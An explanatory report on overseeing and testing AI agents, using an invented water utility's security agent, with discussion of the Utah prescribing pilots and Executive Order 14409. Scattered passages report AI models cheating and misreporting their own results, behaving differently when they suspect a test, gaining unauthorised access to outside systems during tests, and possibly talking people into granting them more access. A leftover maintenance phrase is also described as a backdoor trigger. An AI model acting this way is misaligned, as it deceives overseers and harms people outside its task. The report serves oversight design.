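Human approval, popular because it seems to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement, is a weaker safeguard when reviewers rely too much on the system. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA has a similar concern about automation bias, in which people over-trust a system because it has been reliable in the past. Making an agent more reliable could therefore make its reviewers less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

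The utility's operators would be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Suppose 100 requests a year concern pump controllers and 98 are correct. An operator who approved every request unread would be right 98% of the time but would miss both errors. CISA advises operators to learn how an AI system's false alarms compare with the number of real events. They would then at least know that about two requests a year are wrong.

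A reviewer needs four things to catch those two, and one is time. At ten minutes each, 100 requests a year take about 17 hours, which is easy to staff, but if 30 arrive during a one-hour attack, the reviewer has only two minutes for each. The utility could have the agent rank them, but the agent would then influence what the operator sees first.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, just as the operators watching the pumps do. CISA recommends training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors, and even with their own senses. The separately wired pressure gauge would show whether the pumps are behaving normally, but an intruder trying to avoid notice might leave the pressure unchanged. To detect that intruder, the operator needs to read the original network records. A pump operator may not know how, so the utility may have to keep a security analyst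 on call.

Finally, the reviewer must have the power to refuse. An operator may get the blame for an attack that follows the rejection of a correct request, but can blame the agent after approving a wrong one. Managers should judge refusals by the evidence available at the time. If the agent goes ahead by default after five minutes without an answer, a busy operator can approve a request by doing nothing.

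The utility can run its own experiment to measure the miss rate for its formula, since general warnings do not include one and a rate from another job might not apply in its control room. Over six months, managers could insert 40 false requests among the genuine ones, with the disconnect command disabled for the false ones. Operators would know that tests occur but not when. If, hypothetically, they approved 12 of the 40, the miss rate would be 30%, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly lie between 17% and 47%. The rate could be higher in normal work, since people who expect tests tend to be more careful.

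Whether a 30% miss rate at the approval step is good enough depends on who watches the pumps afterwards. If a second operator watches independently and misses 10% of the errors that the first approves, only 3% of dangerous errors get past both. But if the same person does both jobs, having approved the disconnection may lead them to explain away the fall in pressure. If they then miss half of the errors they approved, 15% get through, which is worse than the 10% that operators missed without an approval step in the earlier calculation.

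### A permission table for the water utility

The table applies these choices to the agent, using only invented figures. Any machine missing from the engineers' list counts as a pump controller.

| Action | Who decides? | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read network traffic and logs | Agent | A copy of the data only | One-way link |
| Disconnect a machine that only stores reports | Agent | Three an hour, then an operator must reset the limit | Conventional program with the engineers' list |
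| Make a pump controller ignore commands from everywhere except the control room | Agent | One station at a time, for 30 minutes unless an operator renews it | Filter at the station |
| Disconnect a pump controller, or a machine that passes commands to one | Operator, on the agent's request | One station at a time, and never while its backup valve is closed | Conventional program and a sensor on the valve |
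| Recommend pump settings | Agent | Shown only after the operator has entered a setting | Control-room display |
| Change pump settings | Operator | No access for the agent | Pump controllers reject the agent's account |
| Edit the agent's instructions, permissions or logs | Engineers, with a second person's approval | No access for the agent | Files on a machine the agent cannot reach |

The third row gives the agent a milder response to a suspected intruder on a pump controller. Operators keep control of the station, and a false alarm has little effect. This response will not stop an intruder who has already taken over the pump controller or the control-room computer, so the agent must still be able to request a full disconnection.

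The limits could fail if the table is out of date. If an engineer lists a machine as a report server and it later starts passing commands to a pump, the agent would still be allowed to disconnect it without human approval. Someone therefore has to check the table whenever equipment changes.

### Before the agent may change pump settings

Letting the agent change pump settings would take more than deleting a "no" from the table. The task would move to strict treatment, and the utility would need a separate error limit for it, because the existing limit covers only wrong disconnections. It should also make these changes first:

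- Each pump controller enforces a minimum and maximum speed and a largest step, using conventional code that the agent cannot alter.
- A gauge independent of the agent's network returns the pump to conventional control if the pressure leaves a safe range.
- The agent uses a different account for settings, which has no power to disconnect anything.
- Operators practise taking over, and a timed drill shows that they can do so before the pressure falls too far.
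- The agent passes a new test on the copied network, including faulty gauges and sudden demand from fire hydrants.

The separate account prevents any single account from both controlling pumps and disconnecting machines. With both powers, a faulty agent could set a pump wrongly and then disconnect the machine that operators would use to correct it. An intruder who stole a single password could do the same on purpose. Separate accounts protect less if one model uses both, so the utility might prefer two systems.

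Even then, the utility should consider what it would gain by letting the agent control the pumps directly. An operator who already works out each setting may need only a minute to enter it, and a conventional controller can adjust a pump to keep a tank at the right level. Unless direct control by the agent saves a good deal of electricity or prevents shortages, recommendations are probably enough. If the utility proceeds, it can start with a narrow range of speeds at one station and widen the range as evidence accumulates.

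### The cost of tight limits

Limits on the system do the most harm to the utility during an attack, when waiting for approval delays the response. If an operator takes 20 minutes to approve a disconnection, for example, an intruder can keep using the pump controller during that time. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from the water sector's security information service, warns that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. Megas and colleagues expect attackers' use of AI to require faster responses.

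The utility can compare this danger with the errors that approval prevents. If the agent could disconnect controllers without approval, it would make between 0.1 and 5 dangerous errors a year, by the earlier estimate. The operators and the backup valve together fail on one in 1,000 of these errors, so the agent would cause a district-wide loss of pressure between once in 10,000 years and once in 200 years. At best, approval would prevent all of these losses.

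Most infections the agent finds may be ordinary malware that cannot operate a pump. Suppose an intruder who can operate a pump reaches a controller once in ten years. Waiting for approval then does more harm than good if the delay raises that intruder's chance of causing a district-wide loss by more than 1 in 1,000, on the lowest estimate of the agent's errors, or by more than 1 in 20 on the highest. The case for requiring approval is therefore strong only if the agent errs often or the delay is short. The milder action in the table helps because it takes effect at once. The utility could also shorten the delay by paying for a night analyst.

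Tight limits also make a system less useful, which creates pressure to relax them. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push organisations towards granting more access, including in high-stakes settings. They add that future systems might persuade people to grant it, or might find their own ways around the limits. In a more ordinary failure, a tired engineer gives the agent an administrator's password to get through a backlog. The utility should send any request for more authority, including one from the agent, to someone who is off shift and has no backlog to clear.

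## Testing for rare failures in realistic conditions

Under the permission table, the agent can only request that a pump controller be disconnected, and an operator decides whether to do it. If the utility wants to drop this approval step because it slows the response to an attack, it needs evidence that the agent makes no more than 5 dangerous errors per 10,000 decisions. The utility calculated this limit from the reliability of its other safeguards. An agent could make errors at twice that rate and still run for months without a visible mistake, so a short trial with no errors is weak evidence that it meets the limit.

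### What a benchmark score leaves out

The vendor will probably offer a benchmark score, which is the agent's result on a fixed set of cases used to compare products. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to how the agent will perform on the utility's network.

Suppose the agent disconnects 99% of the machines that an intruder has taken over, and also 1% of healthy machines that behave oddly. On a benchmark where half the cases are real intrusions, 1 in 100 of its disconnections is wrong. If only one suspicious event in ten on the utility's network is a real intrusion, 1 in 12 of its disconnections there is wrong. The agent is equally accurate on each kind of machine in both places, but a larger share of its disconnections is wrong on the network because fewer of the cases are real intrusions.

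Benchmarks also differ from deployment in their users, tools and opponents. Benchmark cases may come with clean logs, while the utility has pump controllers of several ages and night staff who restart them without telling anyone. An intruder can also study the agent and try attacks outside the benchmark's fixed set. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

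A vendor's good record gives less assurance than buyers might expect. If a vendor's last four products all met their targets and the buyer knows nothing else, the chance that the fifth will too is 5 in 6, according to the formula Littlewood and Strigini use. Even this figure assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones.

Benchmarks are more useful for rejecting systems than for approving them, because an agent that does badly on easy, tidy cases is unlikely to do better on a real pump network.

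### How many trials a limit needs

To estimate its own error rate, the utility can stage suspicious events on the copy of its network and count the dangerous errors. Each event is one trial. If the agent fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

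Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, for example, the utility can say the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5%, so the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. The table shows both versions applied to the limits calculated earlier.

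| Limit on dangerous errors | When it applies | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails | Years of live decisions, if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | Operators and the backup valve work independently | 5,990 | About 9,500 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Operators rely on the agent's own display | 29,960 | About 47,400 | 15 |
| 1 in 2 million | No other safeguards | About 6 million | About 9.5 million | 3,000 |

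Letting operators rely on the agent's display requires 24,000 extra trials, the difference between the top two rows. Installing a separately wired pressure gauge is probably cheaper than running those trials.

The utility should choose between the no-failure and one-failure plans before it starts testing. If it plans 5,990 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 9,500, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. The one-failure plan takes more trials but is less likely to reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in 10,000 decisions, a fifth of the allowed rate, would pass the no-failure plan about 55% of the time and the one-failure plan about 75% of the time.

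Testing only the cases that could be dangerous can reduce the number of trials needed. About 100 of the agent's 2,000 disconnections a year involve pump controllers, and only those can cause a district to lose pressure. A limit of one dangerous error a year is therefore a limit of 1 in 100 of these cases, which 299 pump-controller trials without a dangerous error would support. This works only if the engineers' list of machines is correct and an attack doesn't push the number of pump-controller cases well above 100 a year.

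Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation to a 95% limit. It combines the test result with what the observer believed beforehand. If the observer had no prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of failing before it runs that long again. By the same formula, after 5,990 clean trials the utility would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one dangerous error in the next 2,000 decisions. A 95% limit therefore doesn't mean that the next year has a 95% chance of going well.

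### When the assumptions fail

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the trials are independent and represent real conditions, that the system does not change, and that someone recognises every failure. All four assumptions can fail for AI systems.

Trials can easily lose their independence when a computer generates them. An engineer might write 300 scenarios and have a program make 20 versions of each by changing names and times. If the agent always passes all 20 versions of a scenario or fails all 20, the 6,000 trials contain no more information than 300, and a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that keeps notes between trials may also learn the test.

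Representative test conditions are hard to create when there is an opponent. Random events can simulate worn equipment and careless staff, but an intruder chooses what to do. If an intruder finds a message that makes the agent cut off a healthy controller, the error rate during that attack could approach 100%, even if the agent made no errors when tested against last year's attacks.

Updates change the system, and even a repair can make it worse. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The utility's vendor cannot change the agent remotely, which helps. But if the utility stages an event every ten minutes, 5,990 trials take six weeks, so with monthly updates it would never finish testing one version before the next arrived. It could accept fewer updates, or keep the approval step after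 each one until the full test is complete.

Finally, testers can miss failures. If they recognise only a share d of them, the upper limit rises to 3 ÷ (n × d), so reviewers who notice half the failures need twice as many trials for the same limit. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, a fourth incident turned up in a set of records the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

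A system's description of its own work can also hide a failure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an example. Graders marked some runs of Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating, and peralice at first suspected that the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. The utility's reviewers should therefore judge each trial from the network records, without relying on the agent's explanation.

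### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Such a suspicion may not change what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures show neither the direction nor the size of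 the effect.

Two experiments suggest that the direction varies. peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results come from one artificial setting and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

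Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite bias. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did change the results, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

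A test could therefore make the utility's agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. The agent may disconnect more machines than it would at work if it thinks the exercise is about catching intruders, and fewer if it thinks the exercise is about restraint. Suppose its error rate at work is five times its rate in tests, roughly the difference that peralice's extra line made. A test result of 5 in 10,000 would then correspond to 25 in 10,000 on the live network. More trials would not help, because they would only measure the agent's behaviour in tests more precisely.

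The agent's suspicions during ordinary work matter too. A model that suspects a test in 96% of trials, but also in 96% of its real tasks, may behave the same way in both. The useful comparison is therefore between matched cases from testing and from use, which OpenAI has started to track. The utility could compare the agent's decisions on staged events with its decisions on similar events from live traffic. (If the agent turns out to be a small program that only sorts network traffic, without a language model, this problem is much less likely to arise.)

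### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers knew that rare failures were hard to measure by testing long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even if NASA tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

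Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after they removed the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini show the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

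Self-driving cars face the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the 3 ÷ n rule a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

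More frequent failures are much easier to measure. In an email discussion of the RAND study, Peter Bishop calculated from its graph that a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this estimate holds only if the cars encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and just as often.

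Testing may still be useful for the utility. Its limit of 5 in 10,000 is modest, and Butler and Finelli's figures are encouraging for slow systems. Their hypothetical system makes one decision a day, and engineers can test it ten times a second, so 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets even the one-in-a-billion target. The utility's agent makes five or six decisions a day and could work through a day's worth within an hour on a copy of the network. Marking the answers is the slow part, and Butler and Finelli warn that it can take much longer than producing them.

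The utility cannot directly test its overall goal of one district-wide loss of pressure in 1,000 years, because that would take about 3,000 years of operation without such a loss. It has to test the agent, the operators and the backup valve separately, then combine the results. The combined estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the three fail independently.

Engineers still disagree about how much effort such measurement deserves. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, while recognising that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. If so, an organisation that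 only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The utility's agent seems worth measuring because it does one job and engineers can reproduce its operating environment.

### What to add to the count

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, simulated deployment, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. The utility can combine similar methods, but each measures something different, so it should not add the results into one total.

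Engineers can run many trials quickly in simulation without endangering the public. On the copied network, the agent can face a storm, a broken gauge and an intruder in the same afternoon. But the copy will lack whatever the engineers don't know about the real network. They can check it by replaying past faults with known outcomes. If the copy doesn't reproduce a pressure drop that happened on the real network, failure-free trials on it deserve less weight.

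Stress tests cover known dangers that would rarely come up by chance. The utility might restart six healthy controllers at once, give two machines the same address, or set a controller's clock wrong by a year. The agent should pass every such test, however rare the event. But a pass does not count towards the 5,990 trials, because engineers chose the case for its difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini regard software stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs, with little value for estimating reliability.

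The utility can also use shadow running, in which the agent runs beside the existing process, receives live traffic and records what it would disconnect, while a human analyst makes the decisions. The inputs are real, and the agent has fewer signs that it is being tested. Twenty utilities with similar networks would together collect 5,990 decisions in about eight weeks, while one utility would need three years. If they all used the same version of the agent, however, a fault in it would affect all their results.

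Shadow running has two main weaknesses. The analyst's decision is not always right, so a third person has to examine the cases where the analyst and the agent disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. The agent's decisions also have no effect on the network. If it would have disconnected a machine at 2:00, the traffic it receives at 2:05 still comes from a network where that machine is connected, so the utility can't see how one mistake might lead to the next.

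Simulated attackers, or red teams, look for failures that chance would not produce. The utility could hire a team for two weeks and ask it to make the agent disconnect one healthy pump controller. If the team succeeds once in 50 attempts, the error rate is not 2%, because a real intruder would simply repeat the attempt that worked. If it fails every time, the utility has learned something about that team's skill and the time it had, but cannot turn the result into a failure rate. (Who may run such an exercise on a closed network is a separate problem.)

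A second AI model that checks the first may help, but probably by less than its own error rate suggests. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Running several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that makes one program fail is often difficult for the others. Two models trained on similar data may well share even more mistakes.

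Realistic tests also carry risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it did in all its cybersecurity tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the four incidents Anthropic described in September, a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, although the test instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access.

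The utility should therefore ensure that no cable or wireless link connects its copied network to the pumps, and check this by trying to reach a live controller from the agent's account before the agent starts. A written instruction to stay inside the test is not a substitute for this separation. Without it, an agent working in a realistic copy could cause the loss of water that the test is meant to prevent.

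### Utah's prescribing pilot

Organisations often release a system in stages because they can't collect enough evidence beforehand. Utah began such an experiment on 5 October 2026, when Nolla Health, a digital health company, started using AI to prescribe treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photographs of their faces, and the system recommends a treatment. It handles only medicines that patients apply to the skin, and the company's clinicians take over cases that need anything else.

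*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each recommendation before it reaches a pharmacy. For about the next 500, physicians review prescriptions after the system has issued them. Oversight then becomes less rigorous.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, they can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 3%. Finding none in 500 cases would lower that limit to about 0.6%. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not be missing from the first 600 cases. These limits assume that the reviewing physicians recognise every mistake, including any that a photograph doesn't show.

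Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. KSL doesn't report how many errors there were. If there were none, and the cases were independent and similar to Utah's patients, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.03%, which is far stronger evidence than the pilot's opening stages can provide. The live stages are still useful for checking whether real patients, with their own phones and bathroom lighting, resemble the cases in the earlier test.

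An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, has larger stages. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, describes physician approval for the first 250 patients and review afterwards for the next 1,000. With no failures, the upper limits on the failure rate would be 1.2% and 0.3%. But the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, according to the website of Utah's AI office, case analyses submitted by Doctronic indicate incidents of no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk to patients. Anyone counting failures therefore has to state how serious an error must be to count, since the same pilot can have several small errors and no serious ones.

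### When to widen authority in stages

Whether the next stage is reasonable depends on how many people it exposes and what an error would do to them. After n clean cases, a further N cases could plausibly contain this many errors:

errors to plan for in the next stage ≈ 3 × N ÷ n

For Nolla, expanding from 100 patients to another 500 means planning for up to 15 wrong prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because patients have weekly check-ins and a physician reads every prescription soon after the system issues it. If those 500 cases were clean and the pilot expanded to 10,000 more patients, the figure would be 60, and physicians would see fewer of them. That many errors might be tolerable if they caused irritated skin, but not if they were missed skin cancers.

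If each stage is no larger than all the earlier ones combined, the formula gives at most three errors per stage. Staged release therefore works well when an organisation could survive three errors, would notice them quickly and could undo the damage, but not when a single error could be catastrophic, because an accident may be the first evidence that the next stage is unsafe.

The organisation should also base its decision to move to the next stage on what it found, rather than on reaching a certain number of patients. As KSL describes it, each stage in Utah ends after a set number of patients, with no stated error limit. A better rule would set how many errors of each kind stop the expansion and how many bring back physician approval. Changing the model should restart the count unless the company can show that the change doesn't affect prescribing.

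The formal terms of the pilot provide some protection. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the regulatory relief lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement. Nolla remains responsible for monitoring the system and cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's output. It may also share de-identified patient data with outside auditors vetted by the office to check the statistics. According to KSL, the company sends the state monthly reports of patient numbers and observed outcomes. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful, but patients can make a claim only after they have been harmed.

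Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before the acne pilot began, warns that such staged designs make human review episodic instead of continuous. The objection is strong if the early stages are too small to reveal the errors that matter, as they are here for errors rarer than about 1 in 200. It is weaker where continuous review adds little because physicians approve everything. Having physicians properly examine a small random sample might then find more mistakes, though it would stop fewer of them before they reached a patient.

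The water utility could use smaller stages for its pump controllers. It would keep the approval step until it had collected at least 299 requests without a dangerous error, which would take about three years alone or two months if twenty similar utilities pooled their records. It could then let the agent act without approval at one station, preferably one whose district can draw water from neighbouring districts. The network equipment would still block a second disconnection until an engineer had checked the first. If the agent wrongly cut off that station's controller, the utility would restore the approval step the same day and restart the count from zero after the repair.

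## Checking a system when access to it is restricted

Suppose the utility's agent has now made 299 pump-controller requests without a dangerous error, and the manager wants to drop the approval step at one station. The utility's staff graded every case, so the town council, the residents and the insurer have only the utility's word. An independent assessor, who did not build the system and gains nothing from its approval, could check the count, but the network is closed and the vendor treats the model as a trade secret.

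Nobody involved has all the facts. The vendor knows how it trained the agent, and the utility knows how the agent behaves in operation. An outside expert may be better than either at finding faults, but may not have access to the training records or the logs.

### What each kind of access can support

| Access | Who can grant it | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries: the assessor sends inputs and reads the outputs | Vendor or utility | An upper limit on the error rate for cases like those in the test | Behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to try |
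| Model weights: the numbers a model learns in training | Developer | Whether internal signals or further training bring out behaviour that queries missed | How operators use the model |
| Training records | Developer | Whether the training data included the test cases, and which behaviour the developer rewarded | Whether the training worked |
| Operating logs | Utility | How often the agent acts, exceeds its permissions or has a request refused | Whether a decision was right, if the log holds too little detail |
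| Incident records | Utility, and the vendor for its other customers | That a kind of failure has happened, and how people responded | That no unrecorded failures happened |

Checking most useful claims requires several of the kinds of access listed in the table. To support a claim that the agent makes at most one dangerous error in 100 pump-controller requests, the assessor would query the agent on the copied network, use the logs to check that the staged events resemble real ones, and use the training records to check whether the agent had already seen the test.

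Queries are enough for counting ordinary errors, but they are a poor way to find a rare trigger. Suppose a leftover maintenance phrase makes the agent cut off a healthy controller. If the phrase is four words from a vocabulary of 2,000, there are 16 trillion possibilities, and an assessor who tried a million at random would have about a one-in-16-million chance of finding it. With the weights, the assessor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a disconnection and use that to guide the search. The training records might also contain the phrase.

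*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model miss problems they could find with access to its inner workings and to information about how the developer built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ties the access auditors need to the assurance level, meaning how much confidence the audit is supposed to justify. Higher levels will probably require the model's raw output scores, its weights and internal activity, or permission to modify it, for example by training it further. Auditors should also see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. At the utility, these documents might show that a manager had overruled an engineer's warning about the agent, which auditors could not learn by querying the model.

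*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies similar reasoning to auditors inside a developer. Below a minimum level of access, an auditor can offer only "limited assurance", which in auditing means roughly that the auditor has so far seen nothing that contradicts the claim. If the developer restricts some kinds of information, the auditor can judge what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works. If the developer withholds the most sensitive kind, the auditor can offer no assurance about the model itself.

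Both works also warn that deep access is dangerous. An assessor with a copy of the weights is one more target for a thief, and an assessor with the utility's logs can learn much about the layout of its network. It is therefore sensible to grant only the access needed to check the claim. For example, an assessor doesn't need the weights to confirm that the installed agent is the version that passed the test. The vendor and the utility can each compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, while the assessor watches and compares the two hashes.

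How records are chosen can matter more than how many are read. Suppose 20 of the year's 2,000 disconnections were wrong but the utility reports only two. If the utility picks the 300 records that the assessor reads, it can leave out the other 18. If the assessor picks 300 at random, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 18. Reading 300 records at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours.

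### Ways to let an assessor in

The most direct approach is to give access to a few outsiders who have passed a security check and signed a confidentiality agreement. They can read the real logs and question night-shift staff. The utility should let them choose their own samples and report to its board, because a manager who receives the only copy of a bad report can suppress it. The main weakness is that few people qualify. If only three firms in the country can do the work and the utility chooses among them every year, each has a reason to soften its criticism. Other experts can't repeat the analysis either, so an assessor's mistake may go uncorrected for years.

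Governments can use standing institutions instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes contractor-run research centres that depend on federal support. Each must keep a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. This relationship is supposed to help the centre keep expert staff and give objective advice. It also gives the government qualified people who already have secure buildings. But a centre that criticised its sponsor would be criticising its main source of income, so it is a better check on a company than on the sponsor.

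If outsiders can't enter, the utility can send out a copy of the network with invented names, addresses and traffic. Any laboratory could then run the agent and publish what it found. But in removing secrets, engineers may also remove whatever causes the errors. For example, the utility would probably delete the maintenance notes because they contain staff names and shift times, but only those notes explain why some controllers restart at night.

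The utility can measure this loss by running the agent on the same 1,000 events in both versions. If the agent decides differently on 30 of them, the error rate on the substitute could be wrong by as much as three percentage points. That is 60 times the utility's limit of 5 in 10,000, so a good result from the outside laboratory would provide almost no evidence that the agent meets that limit. Tests on the substitute could still expose gross faults.

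An assessor can also write a test, carry it into the closed network and bring out only the results, so the real data stay inside. However, the utility's staff might run the test several times and report the best attempt. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit passes the 5,990-trial test only 5% of the time, but with ten attempts on fresh events it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The assessor should therefore be present when the test is run. Each test can be used only once, because the vendor may learn the questions after the staff have seen them. The utility also has to inspect the assessor's files before loading them, since they could carry malware.

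None of these arrangements informs the public unless somebody publishes a summary. A statement that "the agent passed" could describe 30 trials without an error, which support an upper limit of about 10% on the error rate, or 5,990, which support a limit of 0.05%. The utility could publish the number of trials, the number of failures, the pass mark and the assessor's name without helping an intruder much, though readers would still have to trust the figures. It could also promise in advance to publish any disagreement between the assessor and its own engineers.

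A government can also stop publishing summaries. Gizmodo relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put a new executive order into effect. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, had become the federal government's main AI testing unit.

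### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the most important current attempt to assess AI models in secret. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model reaches the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

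The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

- ask whether a model still in development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

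By the order's wording, the government's 30-day review ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although people often describe it as a review before public release. If the partners use the model for two months before the public release, any changes the developer makes in that time would come after the review.

Reviewers can answer some questions within 30 days. One successful break-in on a test network shows that a model can do it, so reviewers might find that out in an afternoon. Showing that a model almost never does something takes far longer. At the utility's pace of one staged event every ten minutes, 30 days allows 4,320 trials, fewer than the 5,990 the utility needs. Reviewers could run many copies of the model at once, but people would still have to mark the answers.

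The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit for new models. Developers may still feel some pressure to cooperate, because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in the same month. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems creates a target for attackers. A developer that takes part may face closer questions about its model's design, training data and red-teaming results.

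The benchmark covers only cyber ability. The order also directs Homeland Security to help local utilities and other infrastructure operators get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so the invented utility could end up with one of these models on its pump network. The model's designation would be good evidence that it can work out how intruders break in, but wouldn't show how often it would disconnect a healthy pump controller.

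### One official, two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outsider with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake. The federation also criticises the lack of criteria for trusted partners, because without them nobody can properly assess whether a company is eligible.

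The order spreads the power a little. Three departments develop the benchmark together, and the NSA's director has to consult other officials. But they all work for the same president, and being consulted doesn't give an official a veto. They could also find it hard to notice their own mistakes. If they set the threshold too high, dangerous models never become covered, so reviewers never examine the models that would let them discover the error.

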